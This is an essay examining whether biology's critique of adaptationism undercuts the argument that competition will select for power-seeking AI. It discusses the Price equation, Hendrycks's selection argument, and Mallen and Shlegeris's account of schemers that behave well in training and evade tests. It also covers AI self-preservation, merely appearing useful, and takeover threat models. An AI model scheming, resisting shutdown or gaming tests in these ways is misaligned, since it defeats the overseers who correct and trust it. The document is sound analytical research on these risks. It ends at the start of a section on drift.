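# Does the critique of adaptationism in evolutionary biology weaken the case that competition will select for power-seeking AI?

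## Natural selection, adaptation and the dispute over adaptationism

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the individuals that carry them leave more or fewer descendants. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 as the main, though not the only, cause of evolutionary change. Some researchers who study AI risk expect a similar process to act on AI systems. In their view, as firms copy the systems that do well, build new versions from them and retire the others, power-seeking systems will eventually predominate. This reasoning is called the selection argument here. Power-seeking means behaviour that gains or keeps resources, influence or continued operation beyond what a system's developers or users intend.

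Biologists have argued since the nineteenth century about how much selection explains. Adaptationism is a family of views that give selection the leading role. In the strictest version, selection is powerful enough to explain nearly every trait of an organism as the best available solution to some problem. Critics point to chance, to traits that are by-products of other traits, and to limits on which variants can arise. If they are right about organisms, a prediction about AI that relies on selection may lack adequate support. Whether it does depends on what selection involves and on which of several adaptationist claims the prediction needs.

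### What selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the most widely cited short statement of how selection works in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation); individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness); and offspring resemble their parents (inheritance).

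In 1970 Lewontin's inheritance condition required fitness to be heritable, meaning that parents who contribute a lot to later generations tend to have offspring who do too. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is too strong. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. So the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not, and Lewontin's 1980 version of the condition requires only a heritable trait.

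The conditions for selection are very general. Lewontin noted that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, and that individuals need not compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection occurs. Godfrey-Smith adds that the variation need not be random. Selection can act on variation that is already biased towards useful traits, although it may then explain less of the result. Biology also does not need a theoretical distinction between natural and artificial selection.

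None of these works is about AI, but Lewontin's three conditions do not exclude AI systems and are easy to apply to them. AI systems differ from one another. Later versions inherit weights, code, data or methods from earlier ones, forming what can be called a lineage. Fitness would be the rate at which a variant is copied, kept in use or built upon, relative to its rivals.

One can tell from the conditions whether selection occurs, but not what it will produce. Lewontin describes experiments that illustrate this, though for another purpose. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues added a single RNA molecule to a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and the faster copiers took over. One mutant resisted a substance that slows RNA synthesis. With that substance in the tube, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without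 it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. So the same two molecules, with the same heredity, differed greatly in growth rate in one tube and not at all in the other. Someone who knew only that the tube held varying molecules that copy themselves could not have predicted which would win.

Godfrey-Smith also insists that the variation must cause the difference in reproduction. Individuals with more of some trait might leave more offspring by accident, or because the trait is correlated with another trait that increases reproduction. Either way, the trait spreads without selection acting on it, so its spread alone does not show that it was selected for.

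### The Price equation

A piece of algebra helps to keep these matters apart. The American scientist George Price published it in the early 1970s, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an individual's score on some trait, z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution, so w averages 1.

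The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness with the trait. It is positive when individuals with high scores tend to have above-average fitness, negative when they tend to have below-average fitness, and zero when there is no tendency either way. The transmission term, E(wΔz), covers whatever happens to the trait between parent and offspring. It is the difference between a parent's score and the average score of its offspring (Δz), averaged over all parents, with each weighted by its fitness.

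An example with invented numbers illustrates the two terms. Suppose that, of 100 AI deployments, half have a certain trait (score 1) and a fitness of 1.2, and half lack it (score 0) and have a fitness of 0.8. The average score is 0.5. The covariance is the average of w times z (0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.6) minus the product of the two averages (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), so selection adds 0.10 to the average score. If every successor resembled its predecessor exactly, the average would rise to 0.60. After ten such rounds, if the ratio of the two fitnesses stayed the same, about 98 per cent of deployments would have the trait.

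Suppose developers retrain each new version, and retraining cuts the trait in the carriers' successors from 1 to 0.8. Δz is then −0.2 for carriers and 0 for the rest, so the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.12. The total change is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02, so the trait's average value falls from 0.50 to 0.48 even though selection favours the trait.

A direct count confirms this. Of the next 100 deployments, 60 descend from carriers and score 0.8 and the other 40 score 0, so the average is 0.48. The parent–offspring differences have to be weighted by fitness, because their plain average, −0.10, would wrongly imply that nothing changes. With these fitnesses the break-even point is a cut of one sixth. A smaller cut only slows the trait's spread, while a larger one makes the trait decline.

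Biased inheritance can cancel the effect of selection. Godfrey-Smith describes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealth varies, wealthier individuals have more offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable. The population meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. But offspring tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, and in Brandon's numbers this exactly offsets the higher fertility of the wealthy, so the distribution of wealth doesn't change from one generation to the next. Godfrey-Smith calls the example a toy but regards biased inheritance as a real possibility. It seems likely in AI, since much of what developers do is change a system between one version and the next.

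Gardner shows that one can also write the selection term as the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.25, which again gives 0.10. The variance matters because selection has little variation to act on when a trait is rare. If only one deployment in a hundred had the trait, the same advantage would increase its share by about half a percentage point in the first round instead of ten.

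Price's equation is true by the definitions of its terms, so it does not predict anything, and some critics have called it empty for that reason. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer who explains that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection in full generality. Both sides can be right, because the equation can define selection without showing how a particular trait will spread. Forecasting that requires separate information about how the trait affects fitness and what happens to it in transmission, both of which can change from one generation to the next.

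### Adaptation, and being useful now

Selection acts over one generation at a time, but adaptation, the product that biologists care most about, usually takes many generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that conditions like Lewontin's describe a single cycle of Darwin's process, which has to repeat before it can account for adaptation.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favoured it for some effect it had. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave this definition its usual form in 1984, and Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, illustrate it with two examples from the biologist George Williams. Worms improve the soil, but this is a side effect. A worm's gut is an adaptation for feeding the worm, because guts of this kind spread by doing that. A flying fish's fall back into the water keeps it alive,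 but the fall is not an adaptation. The fish falls because it has weight, and selection never favoured heavy fish over weightless ones.

Calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its past, while calling it adaptive, or useful, is a claim about how it will affect its bearer's survival and reproduction. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, show that a trait can be either one without the other. The human appendix is an adaptation because it once housed bacteria that helped our ancestors digest cellulose, but it is no longer useful. Reading is very useful but almost certainly not an adaptation. It probably draws on older, more general mental abilities, which have not changed in the few thousand years since people began to write.

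The same distinction applies to AI systems, though this is an inference that Sterelny and Griffiths do not make. For example, if an assistant stays in use because it is good at talking customers out of cancelling, that skill is adaptive. It is an adaptation only if earlier versions of the assistant spread because they had it. If the skill came with general fluency in language, and buyers wanted the fluency, then the skill is useful but was not selected for. An observer who sees only the finished system can't tell which is true.

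*Adaptation*, a chapter in a Cambridge companion volume, notes that many philosophers endorse Sober's version of the historical definition but fewer biologists do. There is also some disagreement about how much history an adaptation requires. Lloyd, in *Adaptation*, distinguishes any product of selection from an adaptation that many rounds of selection have built up, as if by engineering. When birds eat the more visible moths, the balance between black and white moths shifts. That shift is a product of selection, but it creates no new kind of moth or mechanism. Competition among AI systems could likewise shift the shares of existing designs without building up an elaborate ability to acquire power, so predicting that ability is a stronger claim than predicting a shift.

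### Gould and Lewontin's charge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces the modern dispute to Ronald Fisher, who in 1930 treated selection as the only important influence on traits, and Sewall Wright, who from 1931 defended a mixture of causes. The best-known paper in the dispute is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and by Lewontin, who set out the three conditions above. The spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Mosaics fit them well, but they exist because of how the dome rests on its arches. "Panglossian" refers to Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses were made to carry spectacles.

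Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists for splitting an organism into separate traits and inventing a story about the purpose each one serves. When a trait looks badly designed, they wrote, biologists explain it as a trade-off that serves the best design of the whole organism. When a story fails, biologists replace it with another story about the trait's purpose. If they can't think of one, they assume that one exists or blame their poor knowledge of how the animal lives. For example, biologists first thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they sieved out large particles. Gould and Lewontin grant that the newer account may be right, but they object that when the old one failed, nobody asked whether the zigzag had a purpose at all.

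Gould and Lewontin's best example is David Barash's study of bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked both the dummy and their own mates the first time, but did much less of either on the later occasions. Barash concluded that males guard against being cuckolded and relax once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might simply have recognised the dummy, which Barash could have checked by showing it to a male for the first time after laying. Eugene Morton and colleagues then repeated the work with a closely related species and found that males never attacked their mates. They still kept Barash's explanation, proposing that replacement females might be scarcer in the species they studied, so that males had to treat their mates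 with more respect, and that both results therefore fitted evolutionary theory.

Hypotheses about adaptation can still be tested. Morton and colleagues tested one, and it failed in their birds. Gould and Lewontin retell how Herbert Spencer suggested to Francis Galton that fingerprint ridges protect the delicate mouths of the sweat glands. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful, but that the glands open along the crests of the ridges, not in the valleys between them. Because "plausible stories can always be told," Gould and Lewontin object to accepting a story for its plausibility. They also object to how biologists respond when such a story fails a test.

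They also named the explanations that biologists were passing over:

- Chance can change how common a variant is, and can even establish the worse of two variants in a small population; biologists call this drift.
- A part may owe its form to selection on some other part with which it develops.
- Selection and good fit can come apart: a mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if all the extra young die for lack of food, while corals suit the currents around them largely because the current shapes each one as it grows.
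- Several solutions may serve equally well, with history deciding between them, as in the Bahamian land snails that arrive at thick, white, squat shells through twelve different combinations of growth patterns.
- An organism may put to use a part that was there for other reasons, in the way that people blush with blood that is not red for the sake of blushing.

Several of these involve constraint, the idea that a species' inherited body plan and way of developing limit which changes are possible for it.

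Gould and Lewontin agree with Darwin that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. In a later interview, *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould said that their paper's target was the notion that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms, and that the paper was no attempt to "trash Darwinian natural selection". Some colleagues still felt caricatured, since they had always accepted drift and other alternatives to selection. Gould and Lewontin had anticipated this objection, and said that admitting an alternative in principle means little if one then confines it to cases so narrow that it never matters.

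### Three kinds of adaptationism

The dispute over adaptationism has lasted so long partly because the parties were often defending different positions. Godfrey-Smith (2001) distinguished these positions in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*.

Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection is powerful and acts everywhere, that few constraints limit the variation available to it, and that one can largely predict and explain the course of evolution by looking at selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms is the most important problem in biology and that selection solves it. Methodological adaptationism is the view that researchers should look for adaptation and good design because this is a fruitful way to study living things.

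None of these kinds of adaptationism implies another. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins, who wrote *The Blind Watchmaker*, holds the explanatory kind without the empirical one. Dawkins can accept that most genetic change at the molecular level may happen by chance, because such change does not explain eyes or wings. Even if selection accounted for only one per cent of molecular change, that would be the part that matters to him. The methodological kind can also be held without the others. Ernst Mayr replied to Gould and Lewontin that asking what an organ is for had led to every advance in physiology. Even when the answer is "nothing", the way an organism falls short of the ideal design can show a researcher what else shaped it.

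A forecast of traits depends on something like empirical adaptationism. (This is an inference from Godfrey-Smith's definitions, which concern biology and not AI.) Someone who argues that a trait will become common because it would help its bearers is predicting an outcome from selection alone, and only empirical adaptationism implies that such predictions generally succeed. Selection could be rare and usually weak and still be the only explanation for eyes, so explanatory adaptationism gives no reason to expect a particular trait in a system that nobody has built yet. Neither does methodological adaptationism, which is guidance on where to start looking in an organism that already exists.

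Convergent evolution provides evidence for empirical adaptationism, but whether the claim holds for life in general remains open. In convergent evolution, distantly related species that live in similar ways come to resemble each other, and their way of life predicts the resemblance much better than their ancestry does. A general test is hard to carry out. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed comparing, trait by trait, a selection-only model with one that also includes factors such as drift and constraints. On their proposal, empirical adaptationism is correct if the selection-only model does about as well in the great majority of cases. Godfrey-Smith would rather compare models of similar complexity, so that a selection model has to outperform, say, a drift model with as many parameters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Orzack and Sober searched the literature for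 analyses that met their standard and found four.

The selection argument requires only that selection outweigh other influences on one trait, power-seeking, in the lineages that matter, not that most traits of AI systems be adaptations. The defeat of strict adaptationism in biology would therefore not refute it, but its proponents could no longer infer that a trait will predominate simply because it would be advantageous.

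Godfrey-Smith, following Sober, points out that when people speak of "the power of selection", they mean the power of selection and variation together. A mutation is no more likely to arise because it would be advantageous. Likewise, an AI design that would outcompete every other must first arise, then avoid being lost by accident while it is rare, and survive retraining more or less intact. In the example above, retraining that removed only a fifth of a trait was enough to make it decline, despite its fitness of 1.2 against 0.8.

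## The argument that competition will select for power-seeking AI

The best-known statement of the selection argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition weakens efforts to keep AI safe. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish even though hardly anyone wants them to be. Some developers may well build altruistic AIs, but Hendrycks expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

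### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks first presents the argument as a story. Companies let AI agents write emails and software, then run advertising, then make the strategic decisions that chief executives make now. After months without a mistake, the companies stop checking the agents' work. They give the agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Any company or country that holds back loses ground to those that don't.

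In this story, users give each agent goals and side-constraints, which are rules it must follow while pursuing those goals. A careful company may tell its agents "don't break the law", while a less careful one may only tell them "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks expects the second kind of agent to do better in general because it has more options. Even if it rarely breaks the law, it gains an advantage over its rival when it can do so profitably and unnoticed. Companies then copy the agents that did best.

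The loosely constrained agent can do everything the strict one can do and more, so it can't do worse, but only if it judges every case correctly and other people treat the two agents alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the law adds 20 per cent to the value of a task, that someone catches the agent one time in a hundred, and that each discovery costs the owner the value of 20 tasks. The expected loss is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 of a task, which cancels the gain. Some customers may also refuse to hire an agent that is willing to break the law, in which case it loses business even if it never breaks the law.

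Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's three conditions to argue that selection will act on AIs. Lewontin became one of the best-known critics of adaptationism, but using his conditions this way is consistent with his critique. He accepted that selection occurs and objected to how much biologists explained with it.

Hendrycks thinks AIs will meet all three conditions easily. They will vary, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them, and because a varied group of systems tends to make more accurate decisions than a single one. Later AIs will inherit from earlier ones, because developers modify existing systems, and AIs may imitate other AIs or produce training data for their successors. Even a system trained from scratch inherits the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. And AIs will differ in fitness, because users adopt the accurate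 and efficient ones and rival firms imitate them. Something similar has already happened with web browsers, where Google's Chrome drew users away from Internet Explorer and Microsoft eventually replaced its own browser with one built on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks argues that once the conditions hold, the only open question is how intense selection will be. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if companies and countries compete hard.

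What would such selection favour? Eyes, teeth and camouflage evolved separately in many branches of life, and Hendrycks suggests four traits that AIs might converge on in the same way:

- being useful to the user;
- merely appearing useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear;
- self-preservation, as when an AI becomes so entangled in a company's daily work that nobody wants to switch it off;
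- power-seeking.

The argument is more direct for self-preservation than for power-seeking, because staying in use is part of what fitness means for an AI. Hendrycks describes two ways that power-seeking can raise an AI's fitness. In the first, an agent with more influence and resources serves its creator's goals better, so people adopt it more widely. In the second, the agent uses its influence to persuade or coerce people into keeping it. Only the second clearly leads to power-seeking as defined here, since an agent that collects resources because its owner wants it to is doing its job.

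In an appendix, Hendrycks concedes that power-seeking sometimes lowers fitness. An agent that hoards everything may spread less than one that gives up some of its resources to create other agents like it. He notes that elephants evolve to be much smaller and less powerful where there are no predators. He also rejects the older picture of an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, because such an obsession would be a handicap among rivals that don't share it. So the paper supports the conditional prediction that selection favours power-seeking where it raises fitness.

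The paper's historical evidence is about opacity rather than power-seeking. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned by playing against itself and was much harder to understand. Large language models then picked up abilities that their makers had neither planned nor predicted, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to give bomb-making instructions. At each step developers accepted systems they understood less well in return for better performance. This is good evidence that competition can override a safety property that people value, but it isn't evidence that power-seeking spread, because nobody adopted any of these systems for seeking power.

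### Six premises

To see where biology bears on the argument, it helps to break it into six premises. Hendrycks does not divide it this way.

1. AI lineages vary, later versions inherit traits from earlier ones, and variants differ in fitness.
2. These differences in fitness outweigh chance in deciding which variants become common.
3. Selection can act on power-seeking by itself, and not only on a package of traits that happens to include it.
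4. Power-seeking variants are available for selection to act on.
5. Power-seeking variants spread faster than their rivals in the environments that count, even after everything people do to stop them.
6. Lineages compete as separate units, so that one can gain at the expense of the others and of people.

If all six hold for long enough, power-seeking AIs will predominate. None of them requires strict adaptationism, though some seem to need it more than others.

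Someone who thinks selection explains very little can still accept premises 1 and 6, which describe how a population is organised. Premises 2 and 5 require a large difference in fitness, but only from one trait. If power-seeking makes systems spread 50% faster than their rivals, it doesn't matter if many other features of those systems are due to chance.

Strict adaptationism tacitly supports premises 3 and 4. Someone who thinks that organisms divide neatly into traits that selection can adjust one at a time, and that almost any variant will eventually appear, can accept both premises without further argument. Anyone else has to argue for them with facts about power-seeking in particular. Evidence that training can change a system's tendency to seek power without changing its competence would support premise 3, and finding the tendency in existing systems would support premise 4.

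Hendrycks's paper contains both modest and ambitious versions of the argument. The example of the two side-constraints is modest, since it needs only one difference between agents and a market that rewards it. Elsewhere he predicts "fitness convergence", in which AIs that can edit their own values come to value fitness above everything else, because valuing anything else is a handicap. This would require selection to remove every value that reduces fitness, however slightly, and however closely the value is tied to something useful. He also expects AIs to evolve ways around our best efforts to control them, and supports this with the biologist Leslie Orgel's remark that "evolution is cleverer than you are". Both predictions apply strict adaptationism to minds, so the biological critique seriously weakens them. It weakens the side-constraint example much less.

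### How faithful does copying have to be?

Premise 1 looks like the safest of the six. The best-known challenge to it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is himself very worried about AI. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he answers the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He asks how much selection pressure there is.

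Corporations compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new corporations, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. Much of a company's character comes from its leading officers, and a chief executive can't be duplicated. If a corporation doesn't much resemble its ancestor from four generations back, the effects of any earlier selection have been lost. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage can take 768 generations to spread, by Yudkowsky's figures, and still be intact when another gene arises that depends on it, which is how complex adaptations build up.

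A calculation that is not in the post shows how much fidelity matters. Suppose each round of selection raises the average of some trait by one unit, and each new generation then keeps only a fraction h of the distance the population has moved from its starting point. After many rounds, that distance levels off at h/(1 − h) units. Selection can therefore move the population 99 units if h is 0.99, 9 units if h is 0.9, and only 1 unit if h is 0.5, however many rounds there are.

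Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy weeds out incompetent companies. He compares this to long-lived stars being easier to find than short-lived ones, although no star passes on its longevity. The complex features of companies come mostly from the people who designed them, and selection by bankruptcy adds only a few bits of information. (Choosing one design out of a thousand supplies about ten bits.) He concludes that selection can build complex adaptations only among things that replicate. Their traits and reproduction must vary substantially and stay correlated with each other, traits must be inherited faithfully over long periods, births must be frequent, and all this must continue over many repetitions.

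The post does not apply this list to AI models, and doing so gives mixed results. A computer can copy a model's weights exactly, whereas DNA copying introduces errors. But exact copies don't vary, so a million instances of one model amount to a single variant. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about tiny self-copying machines: if their instructions are encrypted so that any error scrambles the whole, they will replicate perfectly and hardly evolve. AI models vary when developers train a new version, but this also makes inheritance less faithful. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its predecessor's weights, while one trained from scratch keeps the methods and perhaps the data. In the second case, a disposition that existed only in the old weights is lost unless the same training produces it again.

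The number of generations matters too. At four new versions a year, 768 generations take 192 years. Hendrycks replies that AIs may eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and at a thousand an hour, 768 generations take 46 minutes. But AIs that revise themselves this often must already have little supervision, so the speed can't explain how people lost control of the process.

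Firms also learn from one another, which Yudkowsky's account of spin-offs leaves out. One reader commented below the post that a company's successful idea is likely to spread to other companies without anything like reproduction. Another objected that most American manufacturers did not adopt W. Edwards Deming's methods of statistical quality control for decades, and the first reader then weakened "is likely to" to "conceivably could". Ideas in AI may well spread faster. If they do, the lineage that first had an idea, often a training method or a product feature, may gain little from it. Sharing therefore strengthens inheritance and weakens the boundaries between lineages, which supports premise 1 but counts against premise 6.

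Hendrycks responds to worries about copying by arguing that selection doesn't need it. Inheritance requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones to some degree, and the Price equation contains no term for replication. He is right that selection can occur without copying, but his appendix also gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, in which the variation has to be retained "without developmental bias". Retraining that pushes each new version away from power-seeking is such a bias, and it can cancel the effect of selection, as in the earlier example of the 100 deployments.

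Yudkowsky and Hendrycks can both be right, given Lloyd's distinction between a shift among existing designs and an adaptation built up over many rounds of selection. Only the adaptation needs faithful inheritance over many generations. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post describes an extreme case of a shift, in which self-copying machines have a circuit that stops them after a while, and the circuit is broken in a single mutant. The mutant's descendants end up everywhere after one step of selection, which adds no new complexity.

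AI is more like the company than the gene in this respect, because people and training algorithms produce the complicated parts and the market selects among finished systems. Premise 1 therefore holds, but only as a claim about shifts of this kind. Selection between lineages doesn't explain where a sophisticated ability to seek power would come from. It would need another source, and training is the most obvious candidate.

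### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, so an agent can be selfish without intending anything. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow them both. Likewise, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. This definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming, because much of the behaviour it counts as selfish is what customers bought the AI to do.

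We can also infer little about the motive behind a behaviour from the fact that it was selected for. People eat because they are hungry and look after their children because they love them, and hardly anyone does either to spread their genes. Fitness measures how well a trait is doing in its current surroundings, and is not itself a trait that an animal might have or want. Spiegelman's RNA molecules, for example, differed in fitness in one tube but not in the other. So even if competition favours AIs that gain influence, those AIs won't necessarily want influence, let alone fitness. An AI might spread because it never bothers its users with requests for permission. It might not ask because it is eager to please, because of a habit left over from training, or because it has plans that a human check would spoil. These motives produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

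Selection also happens inside a single AI system, during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) describes this selection as acting on "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the network that affect what the AI does. If a household robot earns reward for picking up rubbish, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever circuits led it to reach for the rubbish. In general, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected.

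Mallen and Shlegeris work through the case of a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and on a score from another model. Three kinds of motivation would earn the maximum reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected, such as influence once the developer deploys it.
- A schemer wants something that its deployment would help to bring about. It might care about making paperclips in the long run, and therefore behave well in training so as to be deployed.
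- A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

The list doesn't include the motive that developers usually intend, which is to follow instructions. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that passes them anyway scores higher than one that does what its developers intended.

The three kinds of agent may be indistinguishable in training but behave differently afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek long-term power once deployed, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. Fitness-seekers may keep responding to local incentives. A kludge might behave much as it did in training, or it might take over the world if it got the chance, depending on which drives it contains. Training rewarded the schemer for good test scores, not for having power over people, and its interest in power came with the motive that produced those scores.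 Training can reward power-seeking directly only when it helps within a training task, as gathering resources might in some coding environments.

Training by reward also differs from the competition Hendrycks describes. It acts on parts of one network, and developers choose the reward and test the result before releasing it. For instance, they can credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A simple reward-seeker will accept and reveal its misalignment, but a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. Such tests may therefore remove the clumsier misaligned systems and leave the more careful ones.

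Mallen and Shlegeris are closer to Gould and Lewontin on adaptationism than to fitness convergence, because they treat fitness as crucial but not overriding. They think many current models finish training without learning certain ways of cheating that would have been rewarded, because the models never happened to try them. They also think the outcome depends on what a network learned before reinforcement learning, how simple a motive is to represent, and how quickly the network can act on it. They compare this process to Bayesian inference, with selection as the evidence and these other influences as the prior. The comparison and the post's causal diagrams have had little testing, and Mallen and Shlegeris describe the post as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas.

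In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen considers the model's most important omission to be the possibility that an AI changes its motives by reflecting on them. The AI safety group Redwood Research raises another difficulty in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). Fitness-seeking motives may start out unambitious and turn into coordinated, long-term misalignment during deployment, as instances of a model influence one another through shared context and other channels. If that happens, traits can pass between AIs without retraining, and developers can no longer control inheritance just by controlling training.

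Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts instead from what it calls the persona selection model. A language model can simulate many characters, and on this account an assistant's behaviour depends heavily on the traits of the one it plays, the Assistant. If this is right, rewarding one behaviour may produce a whole personality along with that behaviour, and assessing the fitness of each behaviour separately would be the wrong way to predict what an AI will do.

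### Selection among institutions

People could also lose power without any AI seeking it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems, to the point of an existential catastrophe. In their view, this would not require deliberate action by AIs, only that individuals and institutions follow their local incentives.

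Selection enters when institutions compete. Hendrycks compares a business that insists on human labour with a clothing company that insists on manual looms. If AIs do the work better and more cheaply, institutions that need people less will grow at the expense of those that need them more, and the people they no longer need will have less say in them. Yudkowsky's doubts about corporations apply here, since institutions are poor copiers. But "use fewer people" is a simple trait. A firm can imitate it without resembling its rival in any other way, so it needs far less fidelity than a complex adaptation does. (This comparison is an inference; Kulveit and colleagues do not rest their case on it.)

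The AIs in this scenario may do exactly what their users ask. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't depend on premises 3 and 4, because nobody has to supply a power-seeking AI. Refuting the selection argument would not rule it out, and if it happened, that would not show that the selection argument was right. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques several such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, finds that they combine a steady loss of human influence with uninterrupted technological progress. But an institution that sheds its workers and ignores its citizens may provoke strikes, laws or revolts that interrupt both.

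### Instrumental convergence

The most common argument that AI will seek power is the thesis of instrumental convergence. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. This argument does not require selection between AIs, because a single AI with no rivals could work out that power would be useful to it. Selection can favour power-seeking even in systems that never work this out.

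In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates claims of very different strength. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit is that many agents are likely to pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last claim supports the fear of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

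Defenders of the strong claim often reply that AIs will lack such scruples because training gives them goals we didn't intend. Thorstad accepts that this happens to some degree. For example, one agent learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But misalignment can be minor, as in an AI that values green tea slightly too much, and he thinks the known examples, many from very simple systems, fall far short of indifference to human disempowerment. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and the answer was no, with sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer about a hypothetical case may not match its behaviour when it has the means to act.

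Others have tried to prove that agents will seek power, most influentially Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Suppose, as a simple example, that an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it can stay in whichever of two states it prefers. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three states, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room. So "most" reward functions favour staying on, because staying on leaves more options. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind, and conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

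Thorstad has three replies. First, the theorem concerns only avoiding shutdown, and the step from there to disempowering humanity is a conjecture. Second, the designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this solves the problem, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do. Third, an agent acts on the rewards it has, so the fact that most rearrangements of those rewards would make it avoid shutdown is little evidence of what an agent that values being shut down will do.

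In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to earlier work by Thorstad and others and defends part of the thesis. Using decision trees and an agent that maximises expected utility, with randomly drawn final goals, he finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses. But he also proves that no such notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, we can't say which option gives the agent more power without knowing what it wants, so the thesis alone predicts nothing there. It predicts more when an agent has a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

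The selection argument could fill one of these gaps, although neither Thorstad nor Tarsney uses it this way. Turner's theorem counts possible goals as if each were equally likely, and Thorstad rightly asks why that should be evidence about the goals AIs will have. If AIs whose goals lead them to seek power also spread faster, they could become typical even if they were rare at first. But Thorstad's point about degree also applies to selection. An AI that quietly obtains more computing time than its users meant it to have is already power-seeking, and competition could make most AIs like this without favouring any that would try to take control from people.

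## Chance: when drift outweighs selection

An AI lineage can suit its market better than its rivals do and still disappear. Its developer may run out of money, lose its best researchers, or release a good product a week after a competitor. Premise 2 of the selection argument is that fitness differences outweigh such accidents in determining which variants become common.

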